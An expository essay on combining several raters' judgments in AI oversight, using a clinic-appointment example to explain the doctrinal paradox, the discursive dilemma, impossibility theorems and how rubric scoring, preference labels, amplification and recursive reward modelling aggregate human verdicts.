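# Premise-Based and Conclusion-Based Aggregation of Human Judgments in AI Oversight

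## Two ways to combine judgments on the parts of a question

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces or does and correcting it when it goes wrong. Much of it consists of people reading outputs and judging, for example, whether an answer is honest or a plan is good enough to carry out. Developers also train systems on these judgments, so a mistaken one can affect how a system behaves later as well as let a bad output through.

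An AI output is hard to check when it is too long for anyone to read carefully, or when judging it takes knowledge that no one person has. But someone who cannot tell whether a summary of ten thousand pages of court records is accurate can still tell whether one sentence of it matches one page of the records. In *decomposed evaluation*, people therefore judge the parts or aspects of an output separately, and a rule combines their answers. The alternative is an *overall verdict*, a person's direct judgment of the whole output. Several schemes for overseeing AI systems use decomposed evaluation. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of AI assistants that work on its sub-questions. In debate, two AI systems argue over smaller and smaller points before a judge. In rubric scoring, graders mark an output against a list of criteria.

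Combining one careful judge's answers on the parts is clerical work, but combining several judges' answers can go wrong. Even if the judges agree on how the parts bear on the whole and reason without error, their answers on the parts, taken together, can support one conclusion while their answers on the whole support the opposite one.

### A plan for clinic appointments

Suppose a health service has fewer clinic appointments than patients who need them, and an AI system proposes how to allocate the appointments. Three people, called *raters*, review the proposal. A rater judges an output, or one part of the question about it, and is sometimes an AI model. The main question, called the *conclusion*, is whether the plan is acceptable. A *premise* is a sub-question whose answer helps settle the conclusion, and this case has two.

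- P: the plan is fair between patients.
- Q: the plan respects patients' stated wishes.
- R: the plan is acceptable.

The raters also need a *connection rule*, which specifies how the answers to the premises determine the conclusion. All three accept the rule that R holds if and only if P and Q both hold, or R ↔ (P ∧ Q) in logical notation. A fair plan therefore fails if it overrides what patients asked for, and an unfair plan fails even if it gives the patients it favours exactly what they wanted.

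Rater 1 finds nothing wrong with the plan. Rater 2 thinks it fair but notices that it sends people to clinics they had asked to avoid. Rater 3 thinks it follows the stated wishes closely, and objects that this favours patients who were quick to state them. Their answers, with the majority on each question, look like this:

| | P: fair | Q: respects wishes | R: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
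| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | No (2 to 1) |

Each rater's judgments follow the connection rule, but the majority judgments in the bottom row break it. By majority, the plan is fair and respects patients' wishes, yet is unacceptable.

The health service still has to decide on the plan, and it can do so in two ways. Under the *premise-based procedure*, raters vote on each premise, and the connection rule derives the conclusion from the results. P and Q both pass, so R follows and the plan goes ahead. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, each rater reaches a verdict on the conclusion, and only those verdicts are counted. Two of the three raters reject the plan, so it is sent back. The raters' opinions and the rule are the same in both cases, and the procedures differ only in whether votes are counted before or after the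 rule is applied.

Raters in a conclusion-based procedure may well think about the premises, as Raters 2 and 3 did to reach their verdicts. But the procedure, unlike a premise-based one, does not count their answers on P and Q. So whether a person breaks the question into parts is separate from how the group combines its judgments.

The clash arises because the two premise majorities are not the same people. Raters 1 and 2 accept P and raters 1 and 3 accept Q, so only rater 1 accepts both. Applied to one person's answers, the "and" rule requires that person to accept both premises, but applied to majority results, it can be satisfied without most raters accepting both.

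Suppose instead that rater 2 in the table accepts both premises and rater 3 rejects both. P and Q each still pass 2 to 1, but R now passes 2 to 1 as well. The premise totals are the same in both cases while support for the plan differs, so you cannot tell from the totals alone how the raters would vote on the whole. In decomposed evaluation, an organisation may well give different parts of an output to different people. Nobody then forms a verdict on R, and a conflict like the one in the clinic example would not appear in the records.

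Three raters can each answer P and Q in four ways, which gives 64 possible sets of answers. The two procedures clash in exactly six of these, all of which are the clinic table with the raters in some order. Real raters do not answer at random, so this fraction does not predict how often the clash happens in practice. The clash does require a particular spread of opinion. For instance, it cannot occur if all the raters agree on one premise. If they all accept it, the vote on R matches the vote on the other premise, and if they all reject it, R fails under both procedures.

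With more premises, there is more room for the two methods to give different answers. Suppose an output must pass four tests, and 20 percent of raters judge that it fails each test, a different 20 percent each time. Each test then has 80 percent support, but only 20 percent of raters think the output passes all four.

With an "and" rule and an odd number of raters, the premise-based procedure can approve a plan that most raters reject, but it can never block one that most raters accept. If a majority accepts R, those same people accept every premise, so every premise passes too. With an "or" rule, under which one satisfied premise is enough, the procedure can block a plan that most raters accept, but it can never approve one that most raters reject.

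### From courts to committees

Legal scholars noticed the problem in appeal courts, where panels of judges vote. *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986) is mostly about whether adding judges improves a court's decisions, but near the end it describes a criminal appeal on two grounds, a coerced confession and an improperly selected jury. Judge A would reverse the conviction on the confession alone, Judge B on the jury alone, and Judge C sees no fault in either. If the panel votes ground by ground, each ground fails 2 to 1 and the conviction stands, although two of the three judges believe the trial was defective. The votes follow the same pattern as the clinic table, with Judge C in the place of rater 1.

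The same article distinguishes preferences from judgments, which explains the use of the word "judgment" here. People who prefer different foods need not disagree, but if one claims that meat is healthier and another claims that fish is, each must think the other mistaken. Kornhauser and Sager call such claims judgments. They include claims about value, because someone who holds, for example, that every human life matters equally thinks that those who deny it are wrong. On that view, raters 2 and 3 are making rival claims about whether the clinic plan is fair, and at least one of them is mistaken. Kornhauser and Sager acknowledge that the opposite view, that value claims ultimately rest on preference, is "surprisingly common".

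The 1986 criminal appeal predates the label "doctrinal paradox", which first appeared in a 1992 article by Kornhauser, according to *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory* (Mongin, 2012). The example that made the label famous followed in *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993). Three judges hear a breach-of-contract case in which the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and she broke it. One judge finds both, another finds only a valid contract, and the third finds only conduct that would have breached one. The paradox is called "doctrinal" because legal doctrine supplies the connection rule.

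Later writers, such as List (2008) in *Judgment aggregation*, often date the contract case to 1986. Mongin calls 1986 the wrong reference, and he is right about the name and the contract case, but the criminal appeal from 1986 already has the same structure. Kornhauser and Sager wrote of deciding "issue by issue" or "case by case"; "premise-based" and "conclusion-based" became the standard terms in the theory. In 1993 they suggested that a court facing this choice hold a "metavote", in which the judges first discuss matters such as the seriousness of the consequences and then vote on which method to use.

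Nothing in the table depends on law, and in 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit recast the problem as one that any reasoning group may face. Mongin reports that Pettit's examples included review panels, economic regulators, clubs, trade unions and churches. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, agree that any group of three or more can face the problem once its decision breaks into at least two smaller ones. They add that in most court cases the choice of method makes no difference to the outcome.

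Pettit called the general problem the "discursive dilemma" and asked whether a group should enforce "the discipline of reason" in each member or in the group as a whole. If the clinic raters vote on R, the result respects each person's reasoning, but the group's majority judgments contradict one another. Voting on P and Q gives the group a consistent position, but it also leads to a plan that two of the three raters think unacceptable.

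Many authors treat "doctrinal paradox" and "discursive dilemma" as synonyms, but Mongin separates them for a reason that matters for oversight. The doctrinal paradox is a disagreement between two procedures, so it requires everyone to know which questions are premises and which is the conclusion. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction among the judgments that the majority accepts, and it doesn't require that division.

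List illustrates it with a government that must judge three propositions: that the country can afford a budget deficit, that if it can then it should spend more on education, and that it should spend more on education. A third of the members accept all three, a third accept only the first, and a third accept only the second. A majority therefore accepts each of the first two propositions, but a majority rejects the third, which follows from them.

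In List's example, the group also votes on the link between the propositions. Raters could easily disagree about the connection rule as well as the premises, for instance if one of them held that a fair plan is acceptable even where it overrides patients' wishes. The clinic example keeps the rule fixed and outside the vote, as the contract case did in its legal form. When List and Pettit later turned the contract case into formal logic, they made the legal doctrine one more proposition for the judges to vote on. Mongin doubts that it belongs there, since a doctrine may be a rule or a command, and people don't vote on whether a command is true or false.

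List also shows that majority voting can produce a contradiction exactly when the possible answers to the questions include a *minimally inconsistent* set of three or more propositions, meaning a set that is contradictory as a whole but becomes consistent if any one member is removed. Under the clinic's connection rule, "P", "Q" and "not R" form such a set, because any two of them can be true together but all three cannot. Neither a single yes-or-no question nor a group of unrelated ones has such a set, so ordinary majority votes usually avoid contradiction. A family of impossibility theorems that began with List and Pettit in 2002 shows that replacing majority voting with another rule does not remove the difficulty in general.

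The problem is older than its current names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* credits the French mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson with noticing a similarly structured problem in 1837, the year his *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* appeared. It also credits the Italian legal theorist Roberto Vacca, who described the problem in 1921 in a work translated into English as *Individual opinions and collective deliberations* (2013). Mongin adds the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, who in 1952 extended the theory of voting from preferences to opinions of all kinds. List and Pettit, working half a century later, did not know of his work.

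### Several people, or several criteria

Guilbaud was building on the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 found a paradox about rankings. If voters compare three alternatives two at a time, a majority may prefer x to y, another majority y to z, and a third majority z to x, so no alternative beats both of the others. List treats this as a case of the same contradiction. Any two of the propositions "x is better than y", "y is better than z" and "z is better than x" are compatible, but all three together violate the requirement that a ranking not be circular. The economist Kenneth Arrow generalised Condorcet's finding in 1951 with a theorem about all methods of combining voters' rankings, not only majority rule.

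Two problems in AI oversight have very similar mathematics but differ in practice, so discussions of "aggregation" can confuse them. One is how to combine several people's yes-or-no judgments on connected questions, as in the clinic case. The difficulty in this problem comes from disagreement between raters.

The other is how to combine several criteria into one ranking. A *criterion* is one respect in which people score or rank outputs, such as honesty. Suppose the AI system offers three appointment plans, and a single rater ranks them separately for fairness, respect for patients' wishes, and waiting time. She may end up with three different rankings and need to combine them into one. Arrow's theorem becomes relevant if the criteria take the place of the voters.

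Fairness can appear in either problem. As a premise in the clinic example, it is a requirement, so a plan that fails on P is rejected however well it does on Q. As a criterion, it may be open to trade, so that a large gain in fairness makes up for a few patients sent to the wrong clinic. Raters who agree on every separate score may still disagree about whether such a trade is legitimate, and at what rate. An evaluation in which several raters each score several criteria contains both problems.

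## Why no combining rule keeps every reasonable property

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for a single yes-or-no question that gives a result for every pattern of votes, weights all voters equally, treats the two answers alike and moves with voters who change their minds. The clinic raters face three connected questions, and majority voting on these broke the connection rule. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no other rule can fix this while keeping the features that make majority voting attractive.

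### Four conditions and a short proof

Their theorem covers any set of questions that includes two separate propositions and a compound of them, such as "P and Q", "P or Q" or "if P then Q". In the clinic case R plays the part of "P and Q", because the connection rule makes the two equivalent. List and Pettit place four conditions on a combining rule:

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every combination of answers the raters might hold, provided that each rater's own answers are complete and consistent.
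- *Collective rationality*: the group's answers are complete and consistent too. For each proposition the group accepts either it or its negation, and the answers together obey the connection rule.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if the raters swap their answer sheets, so everyone has equal weight.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which raters accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

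Systematicity combines two conditions. *Independence* means that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the raters' judgments on that proposition. *Neutrality* means that if exactly the same raters accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither.

The clinic table is enough to prove the theorem for three raters. Raters 1 and 2 accept P, raters 1 and 3 accept Q, and raters 2 and 3 accept "not R", so each of these propositions has two supporters. By anonymity, only the number of supporters matters, and by systematicity, the same number has the same effect for every proposition. The group must therefore accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, the plan is fair and respects patients' wishes but is unacceptable, which breaks the connection rule. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept the three negations, so the plan is unfair and overrides patients'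 wishes but is acceptable, which also breaks the connection rule. Universal domain requires the combining rule to handle this table, so the table cannot be excluded as a special case.

The argument extends to any larger panel. Each added pair of raters, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, gives P, Q and "not R" one more supporter each, so the three still have equal support on every larger panel with an odd number of raters. If the number is even and half the raters accept P while half reject it, the group must accept both P and "not P" or neither.

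Dropping anonymity doesn't help much. List's survey reports a theorem by Pauly and van Hees (2006) that the only rules meeting the other three conditions are *dictatorships*, in which the group's answers are always those of one fixed rater.

Neutrality looks like the hardest of the conditions to justify. The proof compares two votes for "the plan is fair" with two votes for "the plan is not acceptable", and an organisation might well want different standards for those, such as requiring unanimity to approve a plan and letting a single objection block one.

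### Independence without neutrality

Dietrich and List dropped the neutrality condition in a 2007 theorem. They kept universal domain, collective rationality and independence, and added *unanimity preservation*, which requires the group to accept any proposition that all the raters accept. When there are three or more raters and the propositions have rich enough logical connections, only dictatorships meet these conditions.

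The set P, Q and "P and Q" is not rich enough for the theorem to apply, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on judgment aggregation mistakenly gives it as an example. Suppose the group accepts P, Q or R only when every rater accepts it, and otherwise accepts the negation. All the raters accept R exactly when they all accept P and all accept Q, so the group's answers always obey the connection rule. The group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the raters' judgments on it, the rule respects unanimity, and nobody is a dictator. On the clinic table, the group would find the plan unfair, disrespectful of patients' wishes and unacceptable. Those judgments are consistent, though rater 3's view that the plan is unfair overrides the view of the other two.

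List's survey gives three properties that the set of propositions must have for the theorem to apply. The set must contain a minimally inconsistent group of three or more propositions. It must also contain a minimally inconsistent group, possibly the same one, that becomes consistent when an even number of its members are negated. Finally, it must be *path-connected*, meaning that a chain of inferences leads from any proposition in it to any other, where each step may take further propositions from the set as given.

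The three clinic propositions have the first two properties. The minimally inconsistent set "P", "Q" and "not R" becomes consistent if you negate P and Q, since a plan can fail on every count. But the propositions are not path-connected. Given that the plan respects patients' wishes, you can infer from "fair" that it is acceptable, or from "not acceptable" that it is unfair. You can never infer a "yes" from a "no", because learning that a plan fails in one respect never shows that it passes in another. A group can therefore set a very high threshold for every "yes" without contradicting itself.

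This changes once the raters also vote on the connection rule, as the judges vote on the legal doctrine in List's *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (2002). The rule then becomes a fourth proposition. Suppose a rater thinks that the plan is unfair and that the rule is false. If the plan is unfair, the rule can be false only if the plan is still acceptable, so two "no" answers now imply a "yes". All four propositions and their negations become connected, and the theorem applies in full.

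The rule that requires unanimity for every "yes" fails in the next table, where rater 2 thinks an unfair plan can still be acceptable.

| | P: fair | Q: respects wishes | Connection rule | R: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group, if "yes" needs unanimity | No | Yes | No | No |

The group finds the plan unfair and unacceptable, exactly as the connection rule requires, and yet it rejects the connection rule.

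There is a short proof that only a dictatorship satisfies these conditions. A set of raters is *decisive* for a proposition if the group accepts the proposition whenever exactly those raters accept it. By independence, if the group accepts the proposition in one such case, it does so in all of them.

Suppose raters 1 and 2 are decisive for P. Suppose also that everyone accepts Q and the connection rule, but only raters 1 and 2 accept P, so only they accept R. The group accepts Q and the rule by unanimity, and accepts P because raters 1 and 2 are decisive for it. The group must then accept R to be consistent, so raters 1 and 2 are also decisive for R. The same reasoning works for every inference, and chains of inferences link all the propositions, so any set of raters that is decisive for one proposition is decisive for all of them.

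Next, if two sets of raters are decisive, so is their overlap. Suppose everyone accepts the connection rule, only the first set accepts P, and only the second accepts Q. The group then accepts all three, so it must accept R, which only the raters in the overlap accept. The clinic table has this pattern, so if raters 1 and 2 together are decisive, and raters 1 and 3 together are too, then rater 1 is decisive alone.

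Finally, the group must accept each proposition or its negation, so for any one rater, either she is decisive alone or all the others together are. If no single rater were decisive, every set that leaves out just one rater would be. These sets have no member in common, so their empty overlap would also be decisive, and the group would accept a proposition that every rater rejects. This would violate unanimity, so some rater is decisive alone. Any set that contains her is also decisive, since otherwise the raters outside it would be, and they have no overlap with her. The group therefore adopts her view regardless of which other raters agree with her.

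The result depends on what it means to reject the connection rule. In the logic that List uses, the rule is false only if this plan is an exception to it. But a rater may reject the rule as a general principle and still think that this plan fits it. If rejecting the rule implies nothing about the plan, two "no" answers no longer imply a "yes", and requiring unanimity for every "yes" is consistent again. Raters who judge by their values often disagree about the connection rule, so it matters whether the organisation asks them about the principle or about the case.

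Rankings of three or more alternatives are also path-connected, and Arrow's theorem for strict rankings follows as a special case.

### What each way out gives up

Slavkovik (2016) points out in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* that the difficulty these theorems leave is closer to having too many rules than having none. Many imperfect rules are available, and they can give different results for the same votes. The clinic table shows how much they differ.

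| Way out | What it gives up | Result for the clinic plan |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based procedure | Independence, for R | Accepted |
| Conclusion-based procedure | Completeness: no group answer on P or Q | Rejected |
| Deciding propositions in a fixed order | Independence, for the later propositions | Depends on the order |
| Threshold above two thirds | Completeness | No answer on P, Q or R |
| Restricted patterns of opinion | Universal domain | The rule does not cover this table |
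| Distance-based merging | Independence | Three-way tie |
| One-way connection rule | Premises that settle the conclusion | Rejected, without contradiction |

The premise-based procedure gives up independence because the group's answer on R depends on what the raters think about P and Q. Its results are consistent as long as the premises aren't logically connected to one another, but it can override a unanimous verdict on the conclusion. If the clinic case had a third premise and each of the three raters rejected a different one, every premise would pass 2 to 1 and the plan would go ahead, even though all three raters would think it unacceptable. This can't happen with two premises, because if more than half the raters accept each premise, at least one rater must accept both.

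The conclusion-based procedure avoids contradiction by leaving the premises undecided. The health service learns that the plan is unacceptable, but the group gives no reason the developers could act on.

A *sequential priority procedure*, which List proposed in 2004, takes the propositions in a fixed order. The group adopts the majority view on each one unless its earlier decisions already settle the matter. If the clinic raters take P, then Q, then R, the result is the same as under the premise-based procedure. If they start with R, they reject the plan 2 to 1. If they then accept P, they must say that the plan disregards patients' wishes, although two of the three think it respects them. If they take Q second instead, they must say that the plan is unfair. Whoever sets the order can therefore determine both the verdict and the official reason for it.

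Giving up independence also lets raters gain by misreporting their views. Under the premise-based procedure, the clinic plan goes ahead against the wishes of rater 3, who thinks it unfair. If she pretends that it also overrides patients' wishes, Q fails 2 to 1 and so does the plan. According to List's survey, a rule prevents this kind of manipulation exactly when it satisfies independence and *monotonicity*, the condition that extra support for a proposition never causes the group to drop it. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, show that deciding whether a rater can manipulate the premise-based procedure is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in all large cases. They warn against treating this as protection in practice, and with only three questions rater 3 can easily see what to do.

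With a threshold, the group accepts a proposition only if a large enough share of raters does, and otherwise takes no position. If the threshold is more than two thirds, the group cannot accept P, Q and "not R" together. If it did, fewer than a third of the raters would reject each one, so at least one rater would accept all three, which no consistent rater can do. In general, the threshold must be above (k − 1)/k, where k is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set. An "and" rule with ten premises has k = 11, so the group can take a position only if more than 10/11 of the raters, about 91 percent, agree on it.

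Small minorities can therefore block everything, and even when the group accepts the premises, it may not accept the conclusion. Suppose four raters out of ten accept both premises, three accept only P and three accept only Q. P and Q each have 70 percent support, which passes a two-thirds threshold. R has 40 percent and "not R" has 60 percent, so neither passes, and the group accepts both premises but takes no position on what follows from them. If you also require the group to accept whatever follows from its other judgments, the only rules that meet the other conditions are *oligarchies*, in which the group accepts exactly what a fixed set of raters unanimously accepts. List credits the first version of this result to Gärdenfors (2006).

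Universal domain is the condition to relax if the raters' opinions have some common structure. List proved that majority voting is consistent under *unidimensional alignment*, which means that the raters can be arranged in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of raters, the middle rater is in the majority on every question, so the group's answers match hers and are consistent if hers are. The clinic raters can't be arranged this way. Rater 3 alone rejects P, rater 2 alone rejects Q, and rater 1 alone accepts R, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line.

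Raters line up from the most lenient to the most severe if they differ only in how strict they are, but they may not if they notice different faults, as the clinic raters do. Majority voting can still avoid contradictions when raters don't line up. With two premises and an "and" rule, a contradiction can arise only if at least one rater accepts both premises, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q. An organisation can check whether any of these three opinions is missing once the votes are in, but it can't guarantee this beforehand.

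You can also change the connection rule. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, shows that majority voting always gives consistent answers exactly when the constraint on the answers breaks down into clauses that each link at most two items. Any two majorities share at least one rater, so if a majority vote broke a two-item clause, some rater would have broken it too. Three majorities need not share a rater, so a majority vote can break a three-item clause that every rater obeyed. Under the clinic rule, a plan is acceptable only if it is fair, and only if it respects patients' wishes. Each of these two clauses links two items. The third clause, that a plan with both virtues is acceptable, links three and makes the majority's answers in the clinic table inconsistent. Without it those answers are consistent, and the plan is unacceptable for some further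 reason. However, P and Q can then rule a plan out but never approve it, so raters must judge R directly.

### Distance-based merging on the clinic table

Pigozzi (2006) borrowed a different method from computer science, where it is used to combine conflicting databases. For each consistent set of answers, the group counts the questions on which each rater disagrees with it, adds up the counts, and chooses the set with the smallest total. The clinic case has four consistent sets.

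| Candidate answers (P, Q, R) | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, Yes, Yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes, No, No | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No, Yes, No | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No, No, No | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three candidates tie, and each matches one rater's answers. The method excludes only the view that the plan fails on both premises, which no rater holds. One of the tied candidates approves the plan and two reject it, so the tie-breaking rule decides the outcome.

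According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duddy and Piggins (2012) object that this method can count one disagreement twice. Raters 1 and 2 differ on Q and on R, which counts as two disagreements, but they differ on R only because they differ on Q. Duddy and Piggins propose counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one set of answers into the other. Rater 1 is then one step from each of the other raters, who are two steps from each other. The totals become 2 for approving the plan, 3 for each of the other two answer sheets and 4 for rejecting everything, which breaks the tie, and the plan goes ahead. In this case the new count includes only disagreements on P and Q, which is why it agrees with the premise-based procedure.

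When the majority's answers are already consistent, the original count returns them. Endriss and colleagues show that the computation can be very hard for large sets of propositions, but the premise-based procedure stays easy to compute.

### How often the two procedures clash

If three raters answer independently and each is equally likely to accept both premises, only P, only Q or neither, then six of the 64 possible sets of answers produce a clash, a probability of about 9 percent. More generally, let a, b and c be the chances that a rater accepts both premises, only P and only Q. A clash needs one rater of each kind, in any of six orders, so its probability is 6abc. This probability is highest, at 2/9 or about 22 percent, when a, b and c are each one third.

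If the four opinions are equally likely, the chance of the problem rises with panel size, to about 15 percent for five raters and 18 percent for seven, and approaches 25 percent for very large panels. Each premise passes half the time, so both pass a quarter of the time. A large panel will almost never accept R by majority, because each rater has a one in four chance of accepting it.

That limit of 25 percent arises because support for each premise is exactly one half. For other distributions, the chance of a clash generally goes to 0 or 1 as the panel grows, because the panel's votes come to match those of the population of raters. Adding raters therefore makes a clash more likely if the population's own majorities clash. Suppose that 40 percent of the population accepts both premises, 20 percent only P, 20 percent only Q and 20 percent neither. Each premise then has 60 percent support and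 R has 40 percent. A panel of three raters from this population clashes about 10 percent of the time, and a panel of 101 clashes more than 90 percent of the time. If instead 55 percent accepted both premises, a large panel would almost never clash.

These figures assume independent raters, and the result depends on how strongly opinions on the two premises are correlated. If raters who like a plan tend to accept both premises, few accept just one and the clash is rare.

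### Probabilities in place of verdicts

The theorems so far concern yes-or-no answers. Raters could instead give a probability for each proposition, and the group could average them. If you treat each "yes" in the clinic table as 1 and each "no" as 0, the averages are 2/3 for P, 2/3 for Q and 1/3 for R. These numbers are consistent, because two events can each occur with probability 2/3 and occur together with probability 1/3. According to List's survey, averaging satisfies the probabilistic versions of all the conditions in the theorems, including anonymity.

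But an organisation that breaks an evaluation into parts may have only the averages for the premises. Multiplying them gives 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, or about 44 percent, instead of 33 percent. Multiplying is correct if P and Q are statistically independent, meaning that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the other. Each clinic rater's own numbers fit the multiplication rule (1 × 1 = 1 for rater 1, and 1 × 0 = 0 for each of the others), but the averages don't. Pivato (2008), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Probabilistic Judgement Aggregation*, reports that the only weighted average that always preserves independence gives one rater all the weight, which is again a dictatorship.

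The gap between 4/9 and 1/3 can change a decision. Suppose an acceptable plan would bring a benefit of 1 and an unacceptable one a harm of 0.6. If the probability that the plan is acceptable is 4/9, the expected value is 4/9 − 5/9 × 0.6, or about +0.11, so the health service should go ahead. If the probability is 1/3, the expected value is 1/3 − 2/3 × 0.6, or about −0.07, so it should not.

Contradictions return when the group turns its probabilities into verdicts. Any single cut-off between 1/3 and 2/3 gives "yes" on P, "yes" on Q and "no" on R. Contradictions can also arise when raters are uncertain. In an example from Pivato, three jurors assign probabilities to A, "if A then B" and B. The first gives 0.95, 0.95 and 0.89, the second gives 0.95, 0.11 and 0.05, and the third gives 0.11, 0.95 and 0.05. The averages are 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, so with a cut-off of one half the group accepts A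 and "if A then B" but rejects B.

Pivato proves that no choice of cut-offs avoids this for every set of propositions, even if each proposition has its own, provided that a probability of 1 counts as true and a probability of 0 as false. The proof relies on the 2007 theorem and takes the probability of each proposition to be the share of raters who accept it. Cut-offs that always gave consistent verdicts would then give a combining rule that met all of Dietrich and List's conditions and treated raters equally. But only dictatorships meet those conditions, and they don't treat raters equally.

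Pivato thinks groups rarely need such verdicts. A group usually has to choose an action, and it can do that by comparing expected values, as in the calculation above, without declaring the plan fair or unfair. This suits a health service deciding whether to run a plan much better than it suits a court, which must give the parties a finding on each ground.

His more basic objection is that averages discard what each rater knows. Suppose a point lies on a square map and two people estimate the chance that it is in the south-west quarter. One knows only that it is in the western half and the other only that it is in the southern half, so each says 1/2, and the average is 1/2. If they told each other what they knew, both would be certain that it is in the south-west quarter. The clinic raters may be in a similar position. Rater 2 rejects Q because he noticed that the plan sends people to clinics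 they had asked to avoid, and the other two may have missed this. If they agreed with him once he told them, all three would reject Q and the plan would fail under both procedures. Pivato therefore recommends that raters discuss the case before anyone combines their judgments, though he concedes that people who trust one another often still disagree after long discussion.

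## Where amplification, debate and rubric scoring combine human judgments

Every oversight scheme has a step that turns people's answers into a verdict on the whole output. A scheme works like the premise-based procedure if it combines several people's answers before that step, and like the conclusion-based procedure if it combines their separate verdicts afterward.

| Scheme | What people judge | What produces the verdict on the whole |
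|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Whole outputs, side by side | Each person's own choice |
| Rubric scoring | One criterion at a time | A rule that the rubric's designer wrote beforehand |
| Iterated amplification | The main question, after reading answers to sub-questions | The person who asked the sub-questions |
| Recursive reward modelling | A whole output, with AI reports on its parts | Each person's own assessment |
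| Debate | One disputed point or, in some versions, the whole debate | The rules of the debate, or the judge |

### Preference labels and rubrics

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots on human judgments, uses *preference labels*. People state which candidate responses to a prompt they prefer, and a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*). The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

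Suppose the clinic raters compare the plan with the present system for allocating appointments, and each prefers the plan only if they find it acceptable. Rater 1 picks the plan and the other two pick the present system. A reward model usually treats the gap between two scores as the log-odds that a person prefers one output to the other, so the best fit to these three labels scores the present system ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than the plan. This is the conclusion-based result, and the labels don't record the raters' reasons.

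In rubric scoring, a rule turns a grader's marks on the criteria into a score or a pass-or-fail result. Liu and colleagues used a rubric to screen the AI-written debates in their study. A language model graded each debate, which passed only if both sides met the standard. This is an "and" rule like the one in the clinic case. When a debate failed, an AI system rewrote it using the grader's feedback. Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in training.

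The two procedures always give the same result with a single grader, but can give different results with three. The premise-based procedure takes the majority mark on each criterion and then applies the rule. The conclusion-based procedure applies the rule to each grader's marks and then takes the majority result. The organisation can't use the conclusion-based procedure if each criterion has a different grader, because no grader has a full set of marks.

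### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification* for tasks that are too big for one person to judge, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. A person breaks the question into sub-questions, copies of an AI model answer them, and the person uses their answers to answer the original question. The model then learns to give that final answer by itself, so its copies can handle harder questions in the next round.

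The person who asked the sub-questions combines the answers into an overall verdict. For the transit system, the sub-questions might compare the usefulness and cost of the two designs and look for risks in each. Christiano and colleagues point out that combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how to compare benefits and which risks to accept. They hope the model will learn these from the person's decisions and eventually help combine the answers too. Nobody has to write down a connection rule, so the person may apply a different one each time.

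Their experiments did not test this step. They replaced the person with a hand-written algorithm and used five mathematical tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, in which nobody disputes how the sub-answers combine. For example, to add up a function's values over a set of inputs, the algorithm split the set in two and added the two totals. When sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive, the algorithm returned a question mark, so it gave up completeness, as the threshold rules do.

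Christiano and colleagues also argue that copies of a model are easier to coordinate than a human team, partly because nobody has to manage conflicting preferences. But the people whose answers train the model may still disagree. Suppose the three clinic raters supply the training data on P and Q, and the model learns to give the more common answer to each. If rater 2 asks it whether the plan is fair and whether it respects patients' wishes, he gets two "yes" answers, and under the connection rule he concludes that the plan is acceptable. Rater 3 would reach the same verdict in the same way, so all three raters would approve a plan that two of them would reject if they examined it themselves.

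Rater 2 can avoid this by asking for facts. If he asks where the plan sends patients who named a clinic they wanted to avoid, he can judge Q for himself, and he will reject the plan. If every rater does this, the group's result is conclusion-based. So amplification can match either procedure, depending on whether the sub-answers contain facts or other people's verdicts.

*Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes a related method for training a model to summarise books. Software splits the book into chunks, people write and compare summaries of them, and the model learns from both. The model's summaries become the text for the next level, where people compare summaries again, and so on until one summary covers the book. People compare whole summaries at each level, but they take the summaries from the level below as given.

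In *recursive reward modelling*, a person judges the whole output with help from AI assistants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of training an AI system to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take people too long, so a simpler agent, itself trained on human feedback, summarises the plot, checks the spelling and reports on how the characters develop. The person's assessment of the novel then trains the system that wrote it. Each new agent can in turn help people evaluate a more capable one.

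If several people did this, each would give an overall verdict and the reward model would pool the verdicts, so the scheme is conclusion-based. But an assistant that reports "the characters develop well" passes on a verdict it learned from other people's feedback, so the scheme then has the same problem as amplification.

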